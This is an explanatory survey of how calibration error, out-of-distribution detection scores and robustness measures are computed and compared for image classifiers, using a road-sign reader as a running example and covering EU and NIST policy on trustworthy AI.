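# Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and robustness as a combined measure of trustworthy AI

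## What the four measures ask of a model

Calibration, out-of-distribution detection and robustness affect whether people can rely on a machine-learning model once it is in use. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 90 per cent confidence are correct about nine times in ten. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs of a kind that the training data did not contain. Robustness means that the model's answer stays right when the input changes, for example through bad weather or tampering.

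Researchers usually measure each property separately. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. In OOD detection, the AUROC is the probability that a detection score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average error on images with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression. The certified radius is a distance around an input within which the prediction provably cannot change. Several groups have tried to report such measures side by side or combine them into one composite score by a stated rule. Most of that work concerns image classifiers.

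### A classifier and its confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one category, or class, from a fixed list. Suppose a carmaker wants a camera system that reads road signs. Its engineers collect thousands of photographs, label each with one of forty classes (stop, give way, no entry, speed limit 50 and so on), and adjust the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. Those forty are the known classes. Anything else the camera might see belongs to an unknown class, such as a sign from another country or the round red logo of a pizzeria.

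Most current image classifiers are neural networks whose last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, and are hard to interpret on their own. The softmax function converts them into forty numbers between 0 and 1, one for each class, that add up to 1. It preserves their order, so the class with the largest logit also gets the largest number. For a sharp photograph of a stop sign, the result might be 0.97 for "stop", 0.02 for "no entry" and the remaining 0.01 spread across the other thirty-eight classes. The system then outputs "stop" with a confidence of 0.97.

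These shares look like probabilities, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that they behave like them. Only a comparison with labelled data can show whether answers with a confidence of 0.97 are right 97 times in 100. Calibration is also distinct from discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. For example, a sign reader that gives every correct answer a confidence of 0.6 and every mistake 0.5 discriminates perfectly, since a cut-off at 0.55 would remove every error. But it is poorly calibrated, because its answers at 0.6 are always right and its answers at 0.5 are always wrong.

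Softmax also leaves no share for "none of these", because the forty shares must add up to 1. When the camera catches the pizzeria logo, the whole amount still goes to road signs. It may be spread thinly over all forty, which would give a usefully low confidence, but softmax does not guarantee this, and most of it may go to "no entry" instead.

### Four kinds of input

How a road-sign reader should respond depends on what is in front of its camera. In *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Spratling (2023) distinguishes the kinds of test data that researchers use, and the road-sign reader can illustrate each.

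The easiest case is a familiar input, such as a clean sign photographed in daylight by the same sort of camera that took the training pictures. Researchers call such images in-distribution, or independent and identically distributed (IID), and the ordinary test set consists of them. The model should assign each image to the correct class.

A model should also recognize familiar objects in changed conditions. It should still respond "stop" to a stop sign when snow covers one corner, the car's speed blurs the picture, or the software has compressed the file too heavily. To test this, researchers either collect photographs that naturally differ from the training set or use a program to damage ordinary test images. How much change a system should tolerate depends on its job. In Spratling's example, an object classifier should still label a telephone with a smashed screen as a telephone, while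 a fault-finding system should report it as a defect.

An attacker can also alter an input to make the system fail. The attacker runs an algorithm that searches for a small change to the pixel values that makes the classifier read "stop" as "speed limit 50". A person would often take the change for faint noise or not notice it at all. As with snow, the correct response stays the same. But the algorithm targets the classifier's weak points, so an image almost identical to the original can be harder to classify correctly than one taken in a blizzard. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on such inputs, with a limit on the size of the change.

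When an object belongs to an unknown class, all forty answers are wrong, and the system should decline to choose. Spratling divides these inputs into two groups. "Novel" images show real things that the list of classes left out, like the pizzeria logo. "Unrecognisable" images contain no real object, only random noise, bare textures, or patterns computed to make a network give a confident answer. Rejecting such inputs is called open-set recognition or OOD detection, among other names, and is closely related to anomaly detection.

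Changed conditions and unknown classes place conflicting demands on a classifier. It should recognize a faded, half-hidden stop sign but reject a bright red octagon advertising a shop, even though the octagon may look more like the training photographs. Spratling points out how a method could do well on one of these tasks at the expense of the other. A classifier that rejects whatever looks odd will catch many unknown objects but will also reject real signs in the snow. One built to tolerate changes in appearance is likely to accept more unknown objects with high confidence. Testing only one task will show the improvement there but not the loss on the other.

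### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for both sides of this conflict, which makes it easy to miss. The distribution is the statistical pattern of the data from which the training examples came. Some work treats the snowy stop sign as out-of-distribution and expects a good model to classify it correctly, while other work treats the pizzeria logo as out-of-distribution and expects a good model to refuse to classify it. A claim that a system "performs well out of distribution" could therefore describe either of these opposite behaviours.

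Spratling traces the confusion to two different distributions, one of images and one of labels. The snowy sign changes the characteristics of the images but leaves the range of labels the same, whereas the logo changes the labels, and the images look different only as a side effect. He also doubts that distance from the training data is the right criterion. Every image outside the training set is new to the classifier, so any line between "in" and "out" is arbitrary. Closeness in pixel values is also a poor guide to difficulty. Two photographs of one object from different angles may have almost no pixels in common and still be easy to recognise, while a classifier can give different answers for a clean image and its nearly identical adversarial copy. He therefore drops the term "out-of-distribution" and refers to known and unknown classes.

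This section distinguishes shift robustness from OOD detection. Shift robustness is accuracy on known classes when the inputs look different from the training data (some papers call this OOD robustness). OOD detection means flagging inputs from outside the training distribution, which in practice are mostly inputs from unknown classes. *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming library for testing how well models express uncertainty, in which performance under data shift and OOD detection are separate tasks with separate test sets. The library supplies corrupted versions of standard image datasets for testing shift robustness, and other datasets, such as Textures and iNaturalist, for testing OOD detection.

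### The measures side by side

| Measure | Question | Test data | Unit | Better | What the classifier needs first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Does confidence match how often the answers are right? | Labelled images of known classes, usually familiar ones | A gap from 0 to 1, often written as a percentage | Lower | Nothing |
| AUROC for OOD detection | Does a score rank unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones? | Familiar images together with images of unknown classes | A probability; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Higher | A detection score |
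| Mean corruption error (mCE) | How often do noise, blur, weather or compression lead to mistakes? | Labelled images of known classes, damaged by a program | A percentage; in the original ImageNet version, relative to a reference model | Lower | Nothing |
| Certified radius | How far can an input move with the prediction sure to stay the same? | Labelled images of known classes, unaltered | A distance between inputs | Higher | A certification procedure |

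The four measures do not match the four kinds of input one to one. The standard test for familiar inputs is accuracy, which is not one of the four. Researchers usually compute ECE on the same images as accuracy, but it concerns the confidence attached to the answers, and they can compute it again on snowy or blurred signs. AUROC always involves two kinds of input, since it compares the scores of unknown objects with those of known ones. The mCE covers changed conditions, but only the types of damage its designers chose. The certified radius concerns deliberate alterations, yet its test set contains no attacked images, because the guarantee covers every alteration within the radius, including those no attacker has found yet.

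To compute ECE, an evaluator needs only the answers and confidences that the sign reader already produces, plus the correct labels. The mCE needs even less from the model, since it ignores confidence. Torch-Uncertainty's standard routine for classifiers tracks ECE throughout training, along with accuracy and two other measures of how good the predicted probabilities are.

OOD detection requires choosing a score to tell strange inputs from ordinary ones. Lafage and colleagues list several candidates: the confidence, the largest logit before softmax, or the entropy, which measures how evenly softmax has spread its shares over the classes. Their library includes fifteen evaluation methods for this task. An AUROC therefore depends on both the classifier and the score. If the carmaker's engineers replace confidence with the largest logit, the sign reader's AUROC can rise or fall even though its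 answers stay the same. The same is true of FPR95, another common measure of OOD detection, which is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95 per cent.

A certified radius takes still more work. An ordinary network has no guarantee about nearby inputs, so an evaluator has to run a separate procedure to prove one. Some of these procedures apply only to a modified version of the classifier, whose answers may differ from the original's. Different research groups also tend to study this measure, using different software. Torch-Uncertainty offers 26 metrics in seven categories, including calibration and OOD detection, but none of the categories covers adversarial attacks or certification.

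### Trustworthy AI in policy

"Trustworthy AI" became a policy term in 2019. That April, a European Commission expert group published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, and in May the OECD adopted AI principles that use the same phrase. The guidelines made technical robustness and safety one of seven requirements, alongside others such as privacy, transparency and accountability. The phrase has since entered lawmaking. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU's main AI law, states that the rules aim to foster trustworthy AI in Europe.

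The best-known document in the United States is the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. It lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful biases under control. Shift robustness fits best under "valid and reliable" and adversarial robustness under "secure and resilient", but most of the list falls outside all four measures. The framework is voluntary and applies to every sector and use. One of its four functions is called "measure", but it sets no metrics or thresholds, so organisations choose what to measure and what result is good enough. NIST is revising the framework.

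Article 15 of the AI Act, by contrast, is binding law. It applies to high-risk systems, including software for sorting job applications and safety components in critical infrastructure. The text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their lifecycle. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in their surroundings, a requirement close to shift robustness. Where appropriate, providers must also guard against attacks that include adversarial examples. The article does not mention calibration or inputs of unknown classes. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requirements for resilience against disruptions of performance.

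Article 15, like the NIST framework, sets neither a metric nor a threshold for what counts as "appropriate". *Recital 74*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Providers must declare their system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under the article, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

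The article does not apply yet, either. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The article does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which now include machinery and follow the rules of their own sectors.

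One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then publishes them in its Official Journal. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Specific metrics are most likely to appear in these standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

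## Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), an evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. Bins are necessary because a classifier rarely gives exactly the same confidence twice. If only one answer has a confidence of 0.9317, nobody can check whether such answers are right 93.17 per cent of the time. The formula adds up the gaps in all the bins, giving larger bins more weight:

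ECE = Σ (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose the road-sign reader classifies 100 photographs. It gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95, of which 51 are right, and 40 answers with a confidence of 0.65, of which 28 are right. Its accuracy is 0.85 in the first bin, where it is overconfident by 0.10, and 0.70 in the second, where it is underconfident by 0.05. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

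A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The sign reader has one point below the diagonal, at (0.95, 0.85), which means overconfidence, and one above it, at (0.65, 0.70), which means underconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may involve only a few images. They therefore print a histogram of the confidences above the diagram. They also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin (0.10 for the sign reader) and suits high-risk uses. But scientific papers still usually report ECE, according to the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026).

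### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues used ECE, with 15 bins of equal width, to show that the neural networks of their day were overconfident. For example, they compared networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, had an ECE of 4.85 per cent. A 110-layer ResNet classified more images correctly, but its ECE was 16.53 per cent.

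Guo and colleagues then varied the design of the networks one feature at a time. ECE rose when networks were deeper or wider, when they used batch normalisation, a technique that stabilises the numbers passing between layers, and when they used weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's internal numbers small. They did not claim to have proved a cause, but they offered an explanation. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the correct class falls. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the negative log-likelihood further only by becoming more confident. That confidence is too high on new images, where the network still makes mistakes. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, the negative log-likelihood on test images got worse even as the error rate fell from 29 to 27 per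 cent.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before softmax. For a sign reader with only three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives the top class a confidence of 0.94. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops to 0.74. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change. Engineers can choose T in a fraction of a second by minimising the negative log-likelihood on labelled images kept out of training.

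Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent. It also reduced the ECE of a DenseNet, another deep network, from 6.28 to 1.99 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction with thousands of adjustable numbers, overfitted the small set of held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49 per cent. On a set of Reuters news articles, where ECE was already low, temperature scaling raised it slightly, from 0.85 to 0.91 per cent.

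Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two newer designs, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. Unlike ResNets, neither relies on convolution, which slides small filters across an image. Both were more accurate and better calibrated than the older networks, even after temperature scaling, and their calibration held up better on corrupted images. Larger members of a family still tended to have a slightly higher ECE on ordinary images, but they also made fewer mistakes. The amount of training data made little difference to calibration. After temperature scaling, one ResNet-based model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether its initial training used 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues concluded that architecture has a large effect on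 calibration. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites a further analysis that also found the newer designs well calibrated.

Minderer and colleagues also examined how much a small difference in ECE matters. They compared two models, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, when each could decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had a lower overall penalty unless the models declined more than 70 per cent of cases. Different penalties could change that result.

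### How the bins affect the result

An evaluator can halve the sign reader's ECE by changing only the number of bins. If all 100 answers go into one bin, the average confidence is 0.83 and the accuracy is 0.79, so the ECE is 0.04. It is lower because the underconfident answers offset some of the overconfident ones. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) lists this offsetting and sampling error as two weaknesses of binning.

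Narrower bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer answers in each, so chance affects the result more. Suppose each bin holds only one answer, and a perfectly calibrated model always has a confidence of 0.75. The gap is 0.25 for the three answers in four that are right and 0.75 for the one that is wrong. The average gap is therefore 0.375, although the true calibration error is zero. At a confidence of 0.95, the average gap would be 0.095. Small samples therefore inflate ECE, especially for less accurate models.

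Minderer and colleagues showed that the number of bins can reverse a conclusion drawn from ECE. They plotted ECE against error rate for a family of ResNet-based models after temperature scaling and found a nearly straight line. Depending on the number of bins, the line sloped up or down, so the more accurate models looked either better or worse calibrated. The researchers recommend considering accuracy and ECE together, because the set of models that no other model outperformed on both measures rarely changed with the number of bins.

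Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, however narrow it is. Suppose the sign reader gives every sign a confidence of 0.80, but is right 95 per cent of the time by day and 65 per cent at night. If half the test photographs come from each, its overall accuracy is 80 per cent and its ECE is zero, but a driver at night would be relying on an overconfident system. Horowitz and Gal (2026) point out more generally in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* that a low ECE does not guarantee calibration for any particular input.

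ECE also ignores every probability except the one for the chosen answer. If softmax gives "no entry" 0.60 and "stop" 0.30, ECE uses only the 0.60. That is a serious omission for a car that should slow down whenever "stop" has a probability above 0.20. Class-wise ECE includes these other probabilities. It bins the probabilities for each class separately, computes the gaps and averages them over all classes (Wang, 2023, *Calibration in Deep Learning*).

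### Other measures of calibration

One alternative keeps the bins but sets their edges so that each bin holds the same number of answers. These are called adaptive or equal-mass bins. With equal-width bins, most of a confident network's answers fall into the top few bins, and the others are almost empty. The evaluator still has to choose how many adaptive bins to use. ECE-sweep, a method by Roelofs and colleagues, automates this choice by adding bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses ECE-sweep for all its measurements of language models.

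The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then the square root, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE. For the sign reader, this gives √(0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05²), or about 0.084, slightly above the ECE of 0.08.

Kernel methods estimate calibration error without bins. To estimate accuracy at a confidence of 0.80, they use all the answers but give the most weight to those with confidence close to 0.80. The result no longer jumps when an answer crosses the edge of a bin, but researchers must choose how quickly the weights fall off, much as they would choose a bin width. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no estimator can reliably recover the squared form of the calibration error from a finite sample.

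*V-ECE* (2026) treats binning as one way of fitting a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence. The ordinary form, with absolute gaps, is less sensitive to errors in this curve, because the curve's exact height doesn't matter as long as it correctly separates the overconfident answers from the underconfident ones. The sign reader's 60 overconfident answers have a total confidence of 57 but include only 51 correct answers, an excess of 6. The other 40 have a total confidence of 26 and include 28 correct answers, a shortfall of 2. The two gaps add up to 8 over 100 answers, which gives the same 0.08 as before.

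The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for probability forecasts in 1950, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. It requires no bins or curve. At a confidence of 0.95, a correct answer scores 0.0025 and a wrong one scores 0.9025. The full version adds up the squared differences for every class, but the calculation below uses only the chosen answer. It compares the original sign reader with two altered versions that give the same 100 answers with different confidences.

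| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for 60 answers, 0.65 for 40 (original) | 0.08 | 0.1675 |
| 0.85 for the same 60, 0.70 for the same 40 | 0 | 0.1605 |
| 0.79 for all 100 | 0 | 0.1659 |

A reader that is right 79% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.79 to every answer has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are more likely to be wrong. Its Brier score is worse than that of the version that separates the two groups correctly. The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Horowitz and Gal used negative log-likelihood to choose between versions of their models because a training method that makes predictions more alike can lower ECE while also lowering accuracy.

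However, the Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so the score alone doesn't show which of the two is the problem. Of the original reader's 0.1675, only 0.007 comes from miscalibration (the square of its RMS error). The remaining 0.1605 reflects how many answers are wrong and how poorly the two confidence levels separate them from the right ones. The original scores slightly worse than the version that gives every answer a confidence of 0.79, although the original's confidence carries useful information.

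### Comparing the measures on 117,702 networks

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They took 39,234 convolutional designs from an existing collection, each trained on three image datasets, and computed up to 102 measurements for the resulting 117,702 networks. Most measures ranked the networks in a similar order. Despite its defects, ECE largely agreed with kernel methods, the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood. Class-wise ECE agreed less well, and with equal-mass bins it tended to rank the networks trained on a reduced version of ImageNet in the opposite order to other widely accepted measures.

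The number of bins, which Tao and colleagues call "bin size", mattered most after temperature scaling. They tried between 5 and 500 bins. ECE after scaling had doubled by 100 bins and quintupled by 500, and the ranking of networks at 500 bins bore almost no relation to the ranking at 100. Sampling error is a likely reason, because temperature scaling leaves little real miscalibration to measure, and spreading the 8,000 CIFAR-10 test images over 500 bins leaves an average of 16 in each. Tao and colleagues recommend reporting results for several numbers of bins. In *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026), however, the ranking of methods stayed stable between 20 and 50 bins. Segmentation models label every pixel, so each image adds thousands of predictions to the bins.

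A network's ECE before temperature scaling also barely predicted its rank afterwards. ECE on CIFAR-10 was unrelated to ECE on the reduced ImageNet, and among the 1,000 most accurate networks the relationship was negative. A buyer who wants a well-calibrated model would have to measure its calibration on the kind of data it will be used on, after any correction.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether robustness could serve as a proxy for calibration. Among the 1,000 most accurate networks on CIFAR-10, those with higher accuracy on corrupted or attacked images tended to have a lower ECE. Most of these correlations disappeared when the comparison included less accurate networks, and so did any link between ECE and the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs.

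Because the network with the lowest ECE may be inaccurate, they proposed a composite measure, the Harmonic Calibration Score. In its basic form, it is the harmonic mean of accuracy and 1 − ECE, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. The sign reader's values of 0.79 and 0.92 give a score of 0.85. An adjustable weight can favour calibration. Without it, accuracy will usually dominate the score, since even the worst-calibrated uncorrected network in Guo and colleagues' tests had a 1 − ECE of 0.83.

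### Language models on Humanity's Last Exam

Evaluators can also measure a language model's calibration by asking it to state its confidence in each answer. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard reports accuracy and an RMS calibration error, calculated from these confidences, on a test of 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale developed with the Center for AI Safety. When the test first came out, every model had an accuracy below 10 per cent and a calibration error above 80.

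The table gives results from the board, which Scale Labs last annotated in September 2026. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* identifies the named models from Scale's figures of 18 February 2026. The last column, calculated for comparison, gives the calibration error each model would have if it claimed 100 per cent confidence in every answer, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
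|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.80 | 39 | 45 |
| Second place | 46.50 | 20 | 54 |
| Third place | 46.44 | 51 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.44 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.64 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.37 | 67 | 76 |
| Last place | 2.72 | 89 | 97 |

The models in second and third place are almost equally accurate, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. The third is little better calibrated than a model that always gives 100% confidence. The board ranks models by accuracy alone, so the ranking doesn't show this difference. Part of the drop in calibration error since the first results also comes from higher accuracy. If a model always gives 100% confidence, its calibration error still falls as it answers more questions correctly.

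These errors probably overstate how overconfident the models are on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models of the time failed it, or did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. This filter selects for questions that models get wrong, whatever their confidence. Mistakes in the answer key also make models look more overconfident, because some confident correct answers are marked wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30 per cent of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The Center for AI Safety now maintains HLE-Rolling, a separate version of the test that it updates with corrections.

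## AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs

A classifier that is well calibrated on road signs may still label a pizzeria logo "no entry". To reject such images, engineers add a detector that gives each image a score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system treats the image as familiar and outputs the classifier's answer. Otherwise it flags the image as unknown. Many detectors work with an existing classifier without retraining it. In the examples below, a higher score means a more familiar image, though some papers reverse the scale.

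### Three ways to score an image

The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Hendrycks and Gimpel found that confidence can be misleading as a probability but still useful for ranking inputs. Their classifier for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91 per cent on images of random noise. But in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher confidence about 90 per cent of the time.

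Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it discards their overall size. The three-class sign reader's logits of 4, 1 and 0 gave a confidence of 0.94, and logits of 14, 11 and 10 would give the same. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps this information. In its basic form, it is

score = log (e^logit₁ + e^logit₂ + … )

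This energy score is the negative of what physicists would call the energy. It equals 4.07 for the smaller logits and 14.07 for the larger ones. Training tends to raise the score on familiar images because it raises the logit of the correct class. Liu and colleagues give an example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network's confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11, a much clearer difference.

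Other detectors use the features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis method first averages the features of the training images in each class. It then measures how far a new image lies from each average:

distance² = (features − class average)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (features − class average)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how features vary and how they vary together within classes. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the training images vary a lot. The detector uses the distance to the nearest class and treats an image as familiar if that distance is short. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales every feature vector to length 1 before calculating the distance. Without this step, the distance depends heavily on the vector's original length, and the detector can miss unfamiliar images whose vectors are short.

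### Computing AUROC and FPR95

AUROC measures how well a score separates known from unknown images, without requiring a threshold. Suppose four known signs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and three unknown objects score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Pairing every sign with every object gives 12 pairs. The sign scores higher in 10 of them, and the object at 0.7 scores higher than the signs at 0.6 and 0.5. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the sign scores higher, with a tie counting as half. Here it is 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, which many papers write as 83.3.

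AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator gradually lowers the score threshold for accepting an image and plots the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted. The area under the curve equals the fraction of pairs, each with one known and one unknown image, in which the known image scores higher. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising the highest score from 0.9 to 0.99 doesn't change the AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC is the same whichever group counts as "positive".

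FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95 per cent, does depend on whether known or unknown images count as positive. If known images are positive, the threshold must accept at least 95 per cent of them. With only four signs, it must accept all four, which puts it at 0.5. The unknown object at 0.7 also passes, so FPR95 is one in three, or 33 per cent. If unknown images are positive, the detector must flag all three objects, including the one at 0.7. It then also flags the signs at 0.6 and 0.5, so FPR95 is two in four, or 50 per cent.

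Liu and colleagues treat known images as positive, as does *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the field's standard benchmark. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) instead treats unknown images as positive. Readers comparing FPR95 across papers therefore have to check which error the metric measures in each.

A score can also be better on FPR95 but worse on AUROC. In Liu and colleagues' test with house numbers as the unknown images, replacing confidence with energy reduced FPR95 from 48.5 to 35.6 per cent but also lowered AUROC slightly, from 91.9 to 91.0. Energy made fewer errors at the threshold used for FPR95 but ordered slightly fewer pairs correctly overall.

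### OpenOOD and its results

Researchers built OpenOOD because papers on OOD detection used different test images and settings, which made their results hard to compare. The first version had nine benchmarks and 35 methods. Version 1.5 covers 40 methods and has four standard tests, each with a different set of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K (1,000 classes) and a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

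Each test has "near" unknowns, which are hard to tell from the known classes, and "far" unknowns, which are easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains other everyday objects, and the far group includes handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-1K covers so many subjects that Zhang and colleagues couldn't divide the unknowns by meaning. They grouped the image sets by how well detectors performed on them, so the lower scores on near unknowns partly result from this grouping. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 individually checked images. The far group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

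The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for five scores that need no retraining. The networks are a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. KNN measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images, and ASH simplifies the features before computing an energy score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
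| Confidence | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis (without scaling) | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| KNN | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

No method was best in every setting. ASH had the best results in the table on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC for near unknowns was nearly 13 points below that of plain confidence. Its results on ImageNet-1K also dropped considerably when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with vision transformers, while a variant of the Mahalanobis method did much better on transformers than on the ResNet. The highest AUROC for near unknowns on ImageNet-1K was 82.16, from ASH on a network trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of the training images. These results are all from the standard test. In a separate "full-spectrum" test,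 damaged images of known classes also count as familiar.

Comparing the two versions of OpenOOD shows how much the test images matter. Both used a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. On near unknowns, KNN beat confidence by an AUROC of 80.8 to 69.3 in the first version but lost by 71.1 to 76.0 in version 1.5. Version 1.5 replaced every image set in the near group and moved two of the original sets, iNaturalist and OpenImage-O, to the far group. Software changes may also have contributed to the reversal.

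### The choice of unknown images

An AUROC therefore depends on the unknown images as well as on the classifier and the score. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on different sets of unknown images, always with EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight supervised classifiers they tested. The best AUROC was 99.8 on iNaturalist plants, 96.7 on NINCO and 83.3 on a set of 50,000 images from other ImageNet categories. A different detector scored highest on each set. These figures overstate how well a detector would do in practice, because each comes from the best detector for that set, and an engineer has to choose one before knowing what unknown objects will turn up.

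Rozumnyi and colleagues also built a harder test from labelling mistakes in ImageNet. The original annotators had assigned some images to the wrong known class, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled "electric ray". The researchers checked 2,597 doubtful images and kept 655 whose subjects were clearly outside the 1,000 classes. These images tend to resemble the known classes because human checkers had already accepted them as members. EVA02-L's best AUROC on this set was 84.2. At the threshold that accepted 95 per cent of known images, its best detector also accepted 65 per cent of the unknown ones, compared with 16.9 per cent on NINCO.

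Another problem with detectors fitted on examples of unknown images is that researchers usually test them on other images from the same set. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared this procedure with a stricter one, in which the detector was fitted without any images from the set used for testing. The table gives average AUROCs for a linear detector fitted on the features and for a score that required no unknown images.

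| Known classes | Fitted, same unknown set | Fitted, other unknown sets | No fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 98.91 | 91.65 | 89.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 80.84 |

Most of the gain on ImageNet-1K disappeared under the stricter procedure, and on CIFAR-100 the fitted detector did worse than the score without fitting. The fitted detector had learned what distinguished one collection of images, which helped little with others. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's separate validation images did not inflate the results in this way.

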